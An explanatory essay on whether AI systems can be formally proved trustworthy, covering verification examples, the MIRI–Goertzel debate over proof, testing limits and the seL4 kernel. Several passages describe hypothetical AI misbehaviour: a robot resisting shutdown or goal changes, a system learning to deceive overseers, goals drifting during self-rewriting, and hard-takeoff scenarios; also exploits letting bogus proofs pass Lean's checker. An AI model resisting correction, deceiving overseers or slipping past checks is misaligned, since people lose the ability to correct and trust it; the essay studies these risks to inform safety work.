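# Whether AI systems can be mathematically proved trustworthy

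## What a proof of trustworthiness would be

Singularitarians expect machines to surpass human intelligence and think people should act deliberately to make that go well. When the word first appeared, in 1991, it meant only a believer in the technological singularity, the moment when greater-than-human intelligence emerges and starts to transform the world. The movement took its later, activist form in 2000, when the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote a set of Singularitarian principles and co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Yudkowsky at first wanted to speed up the singularity, but within eight months he began to worry that a highly intelligent machine would not automatically be benevolent. The institute's research came to focus on that concern, and in January 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

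The institute hoped to see an advanced AI that reliably acts for human benefit, which it called Friendly AI. Some people in and around the institute hoped for a mathematical proof that such a system could be trusted, and critics soon asked what exactly would be proved. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who had for a time held the title of research director at the institute, complained in a 2010 essay on the site of the think tank IEET that people rarely clarified what "provably" meant. He suggested it could mean that mathematical arguments imply the machine's safety, given assumptions that some responsible party finds reasonable. This definition has the right form, since every formal guarantee combines an argument with assumptions, but it doesn't specify what the argument is about, and people have had very different things in mind.

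### The parts of a formal guarantee

Take a conveyor belt with a motor at each end, one pulling left and one pulling right. If both run at once, the belt tears. An operator has three buttons (left, right and stop), and a small controller reads them several times a second and sets which motors run until the next reading. Let L and R stand for "the left motor is on now" and "the right motor is on now", and let l, r and s stand for "someone is pressing" the left, right and stop buttons. A first draft of the controller might be:

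```
next L = not s and not R and (L or l)
next R = not s and not L and (R or r)
```

In words, a motor runs at the next step if nobody is pressing stop, the other motor is off, and the motor is either already running or has just received the command to start. These two lines are the system description. The specification is a precise mathematical statement of how the system must behave. Here it requires that, starting with both motors off, L and R are never both true, whatever the operator presses and for however long.

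The draft fails. If both motors are off and the operator leans on left and right in the same instant, both rules apply and both motors start. Someone who tested the buttons one at a time would never notice. Letting the left button win ties repairs the fault:

```
next R = not s and not L and (R or (r and not l))
```

The proof for the repaired controller is short. Both motors begin off, so the specification holds at the start. Suppose that both were on in some later cycle. Each motor's rule requires the other motor to have been off just before, so both were off. From that state, the left motor starts only if someone is pressing left, and the right motor starts only if someone is pressing right and nobody is pressing left. These conditions cannot both hold, so the two motors never run at once. The proof covers every possible sequence of button presses, including sequences longer than any test.

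A formal proof is a derivation of this kind written out in full. It starts from stated axioms, and every step follows a fixed rule. A small program called a proof checker can check it, accepting it only if every step is valid. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) explains that no mechanical procedure can settle every statement, but that a person or a machine can construct a proof of a particular statement and have the checker verify it. The belt doesn't need a formal proof, because two motors and three buttons make only 32 combinations and a computer can try them all. Four 16-bit sensor readings make about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which is too many to try, so a proof is needed to cover them.

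Formal verification means proving that a system, as described in a model, meets its specification, and engineers use it on real machinery. Much factory equipment runs on programmable logic controllers, industrial computers that repeat a cycle of reading their inputs, running a program and setting their outputs. *PLCverif* (2022) describes a platform for verifying such programs, and *ESBMC-PLC+* (2026), which presents a successor to it, includes a program for two motors much like the belt. The tool proved that the two motors are never both on at the end of a cycle. A second property, about the order in which the motors start, failed. In the cycle when a timer runs out, the program switches motor A on and then, a few lines later, switches A off and B on, so the cycle ends with B running alone. A program can therefore be proved correct against one specification and still be faulty, because the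 proof covers only the properties someone specified beforehand.

The proof about the belt covers two lines of logic. It applies to the physical belt only if the compiled program follows those lines, the button signals are accurate, and a motor stops when its output goes off. The last assumption is false for real motors, which coast. If an operator pressed stop and then immediately pressed the opposite button, both shafts could turn against each other for a second and break the belt, even though the theorem would still be true. An engineer could add a delay to the controller and prove a stronger statement, which would then rest on an assumption about how long the motors coast.

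A machine-checked proof also depends on the checker being correct. Lean, a proof assistant that first appeared in 2013, lets mathematicians write proofs as code, which a small core program called the kernel checks. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean can establish that someone has proved a statement, but not that it is the statement they intended. Even the strictest procedure in that manual, which runs a proof through several independently written kernels, assumes that the logic is sound and that no bug affects every kernel at once. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a release note of 22 July, reports a kernel bug that let a malicious program obtain a "proof" of any statement. A researcher found it with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. Six days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) reported another bug, which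 worked even against the strict procedure. The developers fixed both. An honest mathematician is very unlikely to trigger such a bug by accident, so these bugs cast little doubt on ordinary machine-checked mathematics. They matter more when an AI system writes the proof, and the manual accordingly puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberately deceptive ones.

### Trust and trustworthiness

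The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from trustworthiness, which is a property, and either can occur without the other. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill gives the example of savers who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff too much with their money. A University of Nottingham text gives the reverse case, a friend who deserves trust but is not trusted because of a petty falling-out. *Trustworthy AI Software Engineers* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI, treating trust as a person's decision to rely on a system and trustworthiness as the properties that justify relying on it. A proof can bear only on trustworthiness, whether or not anyone reads or believes it.

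People usually trust someone to do a particular thing rather than trusting them completely. Trustworthiness is limited in the same way. It means deserving to be relied on for a given task under given conditions, whether or not anyone does so. A claim that an AI system is trustworthy is therefore incomplete unless it names the task. A household robot might deserve to be relied on for vacuuming but not for bathing a baby. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) gives an AI system a separate contract for each capability and calls the whole collection its trustworthiness profile.

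Many philosophers would object that this definition describes only reliability. An alarm clock that fails to ring disappoints its owner but cannot betray anyone, and on one family of theories a trustworthy person must act from the right motive, such as goodwill. On the rival "risk-assessment" view, the person only has to be likely to do the thing, for whatever reason. The definition above follows the second view, which is why it can apply to machines. A similar dispute exists in engineering. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) argues that good behaviour is not sufficient evidence that an autonomous system is trustworthy, because it also matters how the system uses its knowledge to reach decisions. Sifakis gives the example of a driving test. An examiner can pass a human driver after a short drive because the examiner can assume that the driver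 understands traffic rules and other people's intentions. An AI that passes the same test has shown only that it can produce the expected outputs under the conditions of the test.

Provable trustworthiness is trustworthiness established by a formal proof and openly stated assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody would need to trust other people if they were guaranteed to come through. A formal guarantee does not entirely remove the need for trust, because people must rely on its assumptions instead of on the system. This is an improvement when the assumptions are few, or are simpler or easier to test than the system.

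### Five senses of "provably trustworthy"

A claim that an AI system is provably trustworthy can mean at least five things:

1. Outcomes: what happens in the world because of the system will be good.
2. Behaviour: what the system does meets a specification, relative to a world model, that is, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
3. Internal structure: something inside the system, such as its goals, has a stated property and keeps it.
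4. Checked outputs: each output passes a check before anyone or anything uses it, whatever produced it.
5. Bounded risk: the probability of harm lies below a stated number.

A household robot might fetch, cook and clean in a flat where a small child lives. It would decide what to do next using a large neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted by training on data.

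Sense 1 requires a theorem that the household in the flat will fare well over the robot's years of service, or at least that nobody will come to harm through the robot. The proof would need a mathematical definition of faring well and a correct account of everything that affects it, including the child, the gas stove and the robot's own circuits. Goertzel doubted that either requirement could be met, because "Friendliness" is a nebulous notion and physicists sometimes revise the laws of physics. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a modest example from computer hardware, the "rowhammer" attack, in which a program electrically disturbs a protected memory cell by rapidly rewriting the cells on either side of it. Even with a valid proof from the circuit diagram that no program can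 alter the protected cell, the attack would still change it. An outsider would most naturally take "provably trustworthy" to mean Sense 1, but it has few defenders, and MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* disclaims it.

Sense 2 is more modest, and the belt controller is a small example of it. Suppose the specification is that the robot's wheels are at rest whenever a person touches it. The robot moves at no more than 0.5 metres per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 1 metre per second squared, so it rolls 0.175 metres and stops 0.6 seconds after a person crosses its warning line. A child who runs at no more than 3 metres per second covers at most 1.8 metres in that time. The two distances add up to 1.975 metres, so a robot that brakes whenever anyone comes within 2 metres meets the specification. The world model consists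 of the braking figures, the child's top speed and the claim that the sensors see everyone in range. If the child arrives on a scooter at 4 metres per second, the theorem is still true but no longer applies. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) uses the name "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that aim to provide this type of guarantee for much more capable systems.

Under sense 3, the theorem is about the robot's internal workings. It might state that the planning program ranks possible actions only by a fixed goal, and that learning and self-updating never change that goal. MIRI suggests that Yudkowsky probably had statements of this type in mind when he spoke of proof. The engineers would have to assume that they had found the part of the software that actually functions as the goal, which is far from obvious in a neural network, and that the goal was a good one. They would also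 need the robot's information to be accurate. Sifakis illustrates this with a machine that says the Earth is flat, which nobody can call a lie without knowing what information the machine holds. If the robot reports that the gas is off while it is on, a sensor could be broken, or the planning program could have chosen a false report because it served some goal. A proof in sense 3 might rule out the second cause but not the first.

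In sense 4, the proof covers a small, separate program rather than the robot's internals. This program checks each command before it reaches the wheels and arms and blocks any that breaks a rule. The approach works best when the output is a self-contained object, such as a proof. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes how, in early 2026, a 23-year-old used ChatGPT and Lean to solve a mathematical problem that had been open for 60 years. Once Lean has accepted a proof, ChatGPT's mistakes elsewhere don't affect the theorem. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues for treating AI-written software the same way: the AI must prove its code correct, and the checker sends back invalid proofs. Kleppmann adds that the hard part then becomes writing the specification.

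A robot's commands are harder to judge in isolation than a proof, because their effects unfold over time. Sifakis objects that checking each action for immediate danger gives only local protection, since a series of individually acceptable actions can end in a state from which there is no safe way out. Suppose the robot is rolling at 0.5 metres per second towards a staircase 8 centimetres away, and the filter checks only the next 0.1 seconds. The robot will travel 5 centimetres in that time and still be on the landing, so the filter allows the command. Three centimetres then remain, but the robot needs 12.5 centimetres to stop, so no command the filter could approve will keep it off the stairs. The filter must therefore also check whether a safe stop will still be possible after each command. That requires a model of the robot's motion, which brings in the assumptions of sense 2. The manufacturer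 must also assume that every command to the wheels passes through the filter.

A proof in sense 5 would show that the robot causes harm no more often than a stated rate, rather than never. Sifakis cites failure rates of about 10⁻⁸ per hour as the standard for safety-critical systems and judges that AI components alone cannot currently guarantee them. At that rate, one robot working day and night would fail about once in 11,000 years, but a million robots working ten hours a day would have a failure every ten days on average. Whether the bound is acceptable therefore depends on how many robots the manufacturer sells. The proof would derive the rate from assumptions about how often each situation arises and whether failures are independent. The result can depend heavily on independence. In another of Sifakis's examples, ten steps that each succeed nine times in ten all succeed with probability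 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, but only if a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. The manufacturer would also have to define harm, since a bound on broken bones doesn't cover a child becoming afraid of the kitchen.

### How the senses come apart

None of the five senses implies another. A robot can keep its stopping rule perfectly and still serve peanuts to a child with an allergy, which satisfies sense 2 but violates sense 1. A robot that lunges across the room to catch a child falling from a chair breaks its rule about moving near people but does what the parents would have wanted. A robot whose goal provably never changes (sense 3) may still drive through a glass door that its cameras missed. Another robot's goals may drift from month to month while a verified filter keeps every command within limits, so sense 4 holds and sense 3 does not. Finally, a bound of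 10⁻⁸ per hour is compatible with an injury tomorrow, whereas a proof in sense 2 rules out the injury within the model but gives no probability that the model is wrong.

The last two can be combined. If a theorem shows that the robot breaks its specification only when some assumption fails, then violations can be no more frequent than failures of the assumptions. Suppose that a child near the robot exceeds 3 metres per second once in 10,000 hours and that everything else in the model holds. The theorem then supports a bound of 10⁻⁴ violations per hour, which is ten thousand times weaker than the rate Sifakis cites. Improving that bound would require better knowledge of children's behaviour or a slower robot, because a longer or cleverer proof from the same assumptions would leave it unchanged.

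Because the senses are separate, an objection can be decisive against one and irrelevant to another. Nobody can write down human values in mathematics, which is a serious problem for sense 1, and for sense 3 if the goal is human welfare in general, but not for the belt controller. The opacity of neural networks is a serious problem for sense 3 but hardly matters for sense 4. Successes do not transfer either. Theorems accepted by Lean are successes in sense 4, but however many there are, they do not show whether the system that wrote the proofs has acceptable goals. Goertzel's essay treated these targets separately. Its arguments from the vagueness of "Friendliness" and from changing physics count against sense 1. Goertzel needed a new argument against the claim that a system would never veer far from its initial goal, which is close to sense 3. The argument was that high intelligence on realistic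 computing resources probably requires a degree of fundamental unpredictability. Even if that is right, it does not rule out sense 4, because an unpredictable system may be acceptable if a small, predictable program controls its output.

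## The argument that powerful AI must be proved safe

Goertzel wrote the 2010 IEET essay in reply to the many comments on an earlier blog post about his project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do the full range of human intellectual work. According to the essay, readers influenced by the Singularity Institute objected that creating an AGI without a proof of Friendliness was essentially the same as killing everyone.

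The argument is roughly as follows. A machine that improves itself may leave people no chance to correct a mistake, and most of the goals it could have would be bad for people. Even an AI that starts with a good goal could lose it, because small errors add up as it repeatedly rewrites itself. No feasible amount of testing can show that the danger is low enough, but a formal proof can. Goertzel complained that he had never found a clear version of the argument, but parts of it are scattered through the writings of Yudkowsky and people close to the institute.

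### A machine that improves itself

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good proposed that machines would one day be able to improve their own intelligence, would then find further improvements, and would quickly surpass human intelligence. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's summary of its case by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, begins with this "intelligence explosion".

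The fullest early treatment is a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2006), which compares an AI's self-improvement to the first nuclear reactor. Physicists in Chicago built the reactor in 1942 by adding layers of graphite and uranium at a steady pace, but the chain reaction could not sustain itself until each fission caused, on average, at least one more. Suppose each improvement an AI makes to itself likewise leads to an average of 0.9994 further improvements. After 10,000 rounds, the pace of improvement has fallen to about one four-hundredth of what it was. If the average is 1.0006 instead, the pace has risen about four-hundredfold. A tiny difference could therefore determine whether a system's improvement stalls or accelerates, and the developers might see only gradual progress beforehand.

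The comparison shows that a sudden jump is possible, but not that AI is near such a threshold, and Yudkowsky admitted having no precise calculation. He thought sharp jumps were the most probable course, but he also assumed them as a precaution, because preparations for a fast jump would still be useful if progress turned out to be slow, whereas a plan that relies on slow progress could fail catastrophically. On this assumption, programmers cannot count on being able to monitor, rewrite or overpower an AI more intelligent than they are, so the first such AI must already have the right goal.

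### The goals it might have

Yudkowsky's chapter describes all possible minds as a huge map on which humans occupy a tiny circle. Two AI designs might resemble each other less than a person resembles a petunia, so it would be a mistake to assume that an AI will share human concerns just because it is intelligent. But engineers don't pick designs at random, so the size of the map is little evidence of how often they would build a bad one. The argument also needs a reason why people trying to build a good AI would fail.

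One reason is that a harmless goal can lead to harmful behaviour. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, and that almost all of them will protect their goals from modification, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. For example, if someone switches off a household robot whose only goal is a clean flat, or gives it a different goal, the flat will get dirtier. A robot that can work this out has a reason to prevent both.

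Another reason is that training can produce a goal that only resembles the intended one. Yudkowsky's example was a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train a machine to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result as the motive of a more intelligent machine. While that second machine is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, but if it became far more powerful, it might find that tiny molecular pictures of smiling faces satisfy the recogniser just as well, and fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard objected that this story combines a brilliant machine with an absurdly stupid recogniser. Yudkowsky thought this was quite possible, because a machine might understand what its makers meant and still act on the code they wrote. Hibbard's objection is stronger if the recogniser keeps learning with the rest of the system than if the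 makers stop training it early. In a later version of the proposal, expressions of human agreement continue to correct the machine's idea of happiness.

### Errors that accumulate

An AI with a good goal would have no motive to replace it. Yudkowsky compares it to a person who wants other people to live, and so would not knowingly take a pill that would make murder enjoyable. The danger is that the AI changes its goal by accident while rewriting its own code.

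Suppose an AI rewrites itself repeatedly, and each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of damaging its goal. The chance of damage is about 0.1 per cent over a thousand rewrites and about 63 per cent over a million. To keep it below 1 per cent over a million rewrites, the chance for each must be no more than about one in a hundred million. The post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* says that the purpose of seeking proofs was to keep each self-modification from adding a significant independent chance of catastrophe, not to feel absolutely safe.

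The figures assume that damage is permanent. Errors would not accumulate in this way if an untouched copy of the original system could inspect every successor and reverse bad changes. But the copy would have to recognise the damage, possibly in a system much more capable than itself, and still have the power to undo it. The premise that there is no second attempt therefore supports this one, because small errors are most dangerous when nobody can correct them.

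### What testing can show

Suppose that a system fails with probability p on each trial, that the trials are independent, and that engineers have run n of them without a failure. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a value of p would make the record less than 5 per cent likely, the engineers can reject that value at the 95 per cent confidence level. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies:

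```
(1 - p)^n = 0.05,   so   p ≈ 3/n
```

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the system fails less than about three times in a thousand.

The same rule works for hours of operation if failures occur at a constant rate. Aviation regulators associate the most catastrophic failures of aircraft systems with a rate of one in a billion per hour. To support this figure by testing alone, engineers would need about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. If the system failed once, they would need about 4.7 billion hours. If each of an AI's rewrites must carry a risk below one in a hundred million, they would need 300 million trials of every rewrite without a failure.

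In 1993, two papers examined whether engineers could avoid this limit. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Ricky Butler and George Finelli, considered the approach of writing several versions of a program separately and combining their outputs by vote. If three versions each failed independently once in a thousand runs, all three would fail together only once in a billion. But programmers who work separately still make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so engineers cannot assume independence. Measuring how often the versions fail together would take about as long as testing the whole system. Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods could not establish the reliability that life-critical software needs.

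In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined how confident a failure-free record should make an observer. If the observer starts with no preference among possible failure rates, then after t hours without a failure, the probability that the system will run for another s hours without one is t/(t + s). A system that has worked for 1,000 hours therefore has an even chance of working for 1,000 more, but only about one chance in a million of working for a billion more. An observer who is confident after a 1,000-hour test that the system will run for a billion hours must have been nearly that confident before the test, for other reasons.

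People can copy software, which gives it one advantage over aircraft. A million copies would accumulate three billion hours of operation in about four months. This helps only if the copies face a wide enough range of the conditions found in real use. *Self-Improving AI and the Future of Computing* (Self-Aware Systems, 2007), a talk by Omohundro, describes a $500 million Ariane 5 rocket that blew up 40 seconds after take-off in 1996. Its software had failed while converting a 64-bit number to 16 bits. The code came from the Ariane 4, where it had worked because that rocket's flight path kept the number small. The talk also describes the 2003 blackout that cut off power to 50 million people in North America. The cause was a race condition, an error that appears only when operations occur in an unlucky order and that tests can easily miss.

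The problem is worse for an AI that improves itself, because after a million rewrites it will no longer be the system that passed the tests. If the story of the smiling faces is right, a system with a bad goal may also behave well while it is weak. And the 3/n rule requires trials whose failures the testers can survive, so n is zero for the first AI that nobody can overrule.

### What a proof was meant to add

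Even if testing is not enough, formal proof may not be the only alternative. Yudkowsky's chapter itself describes how civil engineers justify the claim that a bridge will carry 30 tons. They choose a design they understand and add a safety margin, so they don't need a method that works for any conceivable structure. Testing then confirms what they already have good reason to expect. But a bridge has known loads and can be built twice as strong as necessary, while nobody knows which quantity in an AI's goal could be doubled to provide a similar margin.

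Yudkowsky used computer chip design as his model. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip's transistors after the chip is in a customer's machine, and the chapter mentions a chip with 155 million of them. A new chip takes several years to develop, and almost half of that time goes to testing the design for errors, according to the University of Oxford, which worked with Intel to develop methods for checking chips. In the process Yudkowsky described, a human engineer chooses the intermediate results of a proof, a complex program finds the formal steps between them, and a simple program checks every step. Perhaps an AI could combine these abilities when it rewrote itself, inventing large changes and verifying them with extreme reliability. The chapter calls this "one way" an AI might keep its goals knowably stable.

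In a September 2005 mailing-list comment, which MIRI reprints, Yudkowsky argued that if the axioms are consistent, a formal proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as one of ten, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. The 2006 chapter makes the same claim for ten billion steps. In the comment, Yudkowsky also said that a formal proof does not give certainty, because no one knows for sure that the axioms are consistent.

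If every step of a proof is equally doubtful, a human reader who overlooks an error in one step out of a thousand has about a 1 per cent chance of accepting a flaw somewhere in a ten-step proof, and a chance of over 99.99 per cent in a proof of ten thousand steps. A sound proof checker does not overlook errors, however many steps there are.

Yudkowsky is right about the derivation, but the checker, the hardware description or the specification may still be wrong. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of such a flaw, and that the same flaw would affect every rewrite. The total risk is then 1 per cent whether the AI rewrites itself ten times or ten million times. For a long series of rewrites, this is far better than the 63 per cent in the earlier example, but it is still ten million times the one-in-a-billion figure that testing could not establish, and the proof does not reduce it. A proof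 can therefore keep small errors from accumulating and still not provide the extreme confidence that the argument requires.

The benefit also depends on each rewrite using the same assumptions. The *Tiling Agents* post predicted that self-modification would take place, at least initially, inside a computer chip, a highly deterministic environment. If each new version needed a fresh assumption about people or the physical world, every rewrite would bring a new chance of error, and the risks would add up again.

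The 2005 comment also set the condition that the AI reason deductively at least as well as a human mathematician, which Yudkowsky conceded was as hard as building AI itself. Machines have made great progress toward meeting that condition. Cook notes in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that when OpenAI announced a proof in 2026 settling a long-standing question about the equations of fluid flow, it released a machine-checkable version at the same time. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* describes how a programmer used an AI model to produce a 7,800-line correctness proof for a compiler in about 96 hours. A comparable proof by hand had taken several months. Finding long proofs is therefore a much smaller obstacle than it was in 2005.

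The hope that proof can make AI safe has lasted longer than the group around the institute. *Provably safe systems* (2023) calls mathematical proof "humanity's most powerful tool for controlling AGIs", on the grounds that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel had once been closer to this position. In *Formal Verification of Functional Programs*, written in September 2005, the same month as Yudkowsky's comment, he said that formal verification "would seem to be a prerequisite to safe AGI", because a bug might prevent a supposedly Friendly design from working as intended. Someone can want proofs against bugs without believing that an AI that lacks a proof of good behaviour will probably kill everyone.

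In 2010, Goertzel gave the name "Scary Idea" to the belief that progress towards advanced AGI without a provably non-dangerous design is highly likely to end the human race. No clear argument for it was available, so he reconstructed one from four claims. First, a mind picked at random would probably not be friendly. Second, human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon diverge into something with little respect for them. Third, an AI that reaches a certain level is fairly likely to undergo a "hard takeoff", a rapid and massive increase in its own intelligence. Fourth, a hard takeoff from any design that is not provably Friendly will probably produce a system that does not respect people's right to exist.

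Goertzel accepted that the conclusion follows from these claims but did not accept the claims. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, but thought great intelligence might bring some empathy with it. The institute's side can reply that nobody has shown such a link, and Yudkowsky warns readers in his chapter against inventing reasons why a generic powerful system would be friendly.

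On the fragility of values, Goertzel pointed out that human values already take many forms and have changed over the centuries without collapsing. This is good evidence that people can live with a wide variety of values, but weaker evidence about machines, because those values all arose in people with nearly the same brains and emotions. A machine might lack something that every human culture has in common.

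Goertzel thought a hard takeoff was possible but very unlikely before some system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that level. The reactor comparison partly answers him, since the physicists' progress was gradual too. But they had calculated almost exactly where the threshold was, and they had control rods. If AI developers also received clear warnings and acted on them, gradual progress would give them the second attempt that, according to the argument, they may lack.

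Goertzel had no strong view of how a takeoff would turn out if it began with an AI that seemed friendly but had no proof. He observed that showing that something scary is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. Defenders of proof can reply that nobody should run even a moderate risk of extinction. That argument would make building an unproved AI irresponsible, whereas the Scary Idea predicts that doing so will probably be fatal. It also depends on how much harm waiting would do, and Goertzel thought it would do a lot. Many people die every day, and advanced AI might help to cure their diseases.

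Goertzel's reconstruction leaves out two premises, that errors accumulate and that testing has limits. These premises explain why anyone would want a proof rather than just great care, and rejecting the four claims in the reconstruction does not refute them. Goertzel separately questions whether proof is feasible, partly because safety is hard to define and partly because GOLEM, Goertzel's own candidate for a provably safe design, would need an impractical amount of computation.

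The essay's alternative was to build early systems such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot butlers, and to study their ethics as well as their intelligence. Humanity would then have a better theory for deciding whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over further development. The plan works if dangerous failures first appear in milder forms. There is some reason to expect this, because a system that learns to deceive people will probably be bad at it at first, and people may catch it. The smiling-face machine is a counterexample, because its goal causes no trouble until the machine is powerful enough to satisfy it without people. These examples don't show which kind of failure would be more common.

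### What the proponents asked for

In 2013 Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, explained the institute's position on proof. Attackers had broken several "provably secure" encryption systems, and MIRI accepted that no AI could be proved friendly with complete certainty either, because nobody can be sure that a specification captures everything people care about or that a complex proof contains no errors. MIRI wanted proofs to complement testing and to provide more confidence than people could otherwise have. The proofs might cover only an AI's top control layer, not the whole system.

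Muehlhauser could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably Friendly", but a reader later sent in several passages that came close. In October 2008 Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it. In a post that December, he described a mind that makes "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications", and said he could see no other way to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI. This claim is stronger than the one in the 2006 chapter, which allowed that there might be ways other than proof, but it still concerns how an AI rewrites its code rather than what happens in the world.

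Muehlhauser kept part of the original demand, treating proof as necessary for safety but no longer as sufficient. He wrote that an AI with a proof might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Yudkowsky had written much the same in 2012, saying that doom was guaranteed for anyone who tried to get by with no proofs at all. The accumulation of errors is a reason to think proof is necessary if an AI will rewrite itself a great many times and nobody can repair the damage. But both conditions are uncertain, so "definitely" is much too strong.

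Even well-informed outsiders found the institute's plans hard to follow. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records a meeting held in October 2013. Holden Karnofsky opened it by telling Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that MIRI's strategy often came up as a bad one in talks with the AI researchers Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt. He then admitted that he did not really know what MIRI was doing or why.

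By 2025 the demand for proof had gone. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" when asked whether they are saying that the world needs provably safe AI. *If Anyone Builds It* explains that a proof that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and that the standard probably wouldn't be worth meeting even if people could. They approve of society taking justified risks, but they object to building superintelligence now because they expect disaster. They compare the situation to a car careening towards a cliff, where the passengers don't need a theory of seatbelts to know that the driver should stop.

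This answer is consistent with the 2005 comment, because it rejects proofs about outcomes in the world and the comment was about proofs of code. But it shifts the burden from the builder to the critic. If nobody may build an AI without a proof, the builder has to produce one, and a critic need only point out that it is missing. A critic who says instead that disaster is the expected result has to give reasons for expecting it. The argument then depends mostly on the claims about bad goals and the lack of a second attempt, which Goertzel disputed.

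None of these changes removes the limit on testing, which is a matter of arithmetic. No feasible record of good behaviour can show by itself that a system's failure rate is extremely low, so anyone who claims such a rate needs other evidence, above all an understanding of why the system works. A formal proof can be part of that evidence even if it is not a guarantee. Suppose that engineers, after testing an AI, estimate a 20 per cent chance that its goal will change as it rewrites itself. They then prove that the goal can change only if one of their assumptions is false, and they put the chance of that at 5 per cent. The proof has cut the estimated risk to a quarter, but 5 per cent is still a very large risk to take with a system that nobody could switch off.

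## What machine-checked proofs have guaranteed in practice

Engineers have used formally verified software for more than fifteen years, long enough to see where it fails. seL4, an operating-system kernel, is one of the best-documented examples. A kernel controls the hardware and decides which memory and devices each program may use, so a single error in it can undo every other protection on the machine.

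### The seL4 kernel

Trustworthy Systems, a research group in Sydney, completed the main proof in 2009. According to the group's *Proof Statistics*, the kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, and the proof covered 7,500 of the C lines. People wrote the 200,000-line proof by hand in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean, and Isabelle checked it. Design, programming and proof together took about 25 person-years. Part of that went into new tools, and the group thought it could do the job again in less than 10.

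The group found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 through testing and early use and 144 during verification. Many of the 144 were typos or misreadings of the specification, but some could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in. The kernel had seen little use before verification began, so these counts aren't a fair comparison of proof with testing.

The central theorem, called functional correctness, is that the C code can do only what an abstract specification of the kernel allows. The specification describes what each request to the kernel does, and it is about a third as long as the code when both are written in the same notation. Like the conveyor belt proof, this one relies on statements that stay true from step to step. The belt needed one (the two motors never run at once), while the kernel needed more than 150, many about how its records in memory refer to one another. If the assumptions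 hold, no program, even one designed to attack the kernel, can crash it or send it into an endless loop. The theorem doesn't show that the specification describes what users want, but people can review the specification more easily than the code because it is shorter and simpler.

Further proofs show that the specification prevents a program from changing another program's data without authorisation, blocking its access to resources or reading its secrets. For some processors, a proof also shows that the machine code matches the C code, so users need not trust the compiler. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, treat this chain of proofs as a base for building larger verified systems.

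seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what could still go wrong. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, although the proof does not cover them. The hardware must behave as the model describes. Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor, and they must not overwrite the kernel. One part of the argument, about how the kernel reaches its own memory, depends on conditions that people listed by hand and may have listed incompletely. The logic must also be consistent, and Isabelle must have checked the proof correctly, but the developers think these two assumptions are much less likely to fail than the ones about hardware and unverified code.

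The developers know that the theorem about secrets covers only the channels of information in the model, and that the model leaves out timing. *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (Chlipala, 2018) gives the example of Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets from a processor by measuring how long it takes to fetch data.

The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defects since 2009 in its verified code, which is now about 10,000 lines long. Over the same period, the developers found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. These are the developers' own counts, and they may slightly overstate the proof's benefit because many of the tests target the unverified code. Still, the verified code has been in continuous use for over a decade, and a kernel of that size would normally have had a small but steady number of bugs.

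The US military research agency DARPA arranged a more hostile test in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012. The programme rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. On the helicopter, seL4 isolated the programs on one of the onboard computers from each other. DARPA gave professional hackers six weeks and full control of a section of this computer used for non-essential work such as running the camera, but they could not get from there to the flight controls.

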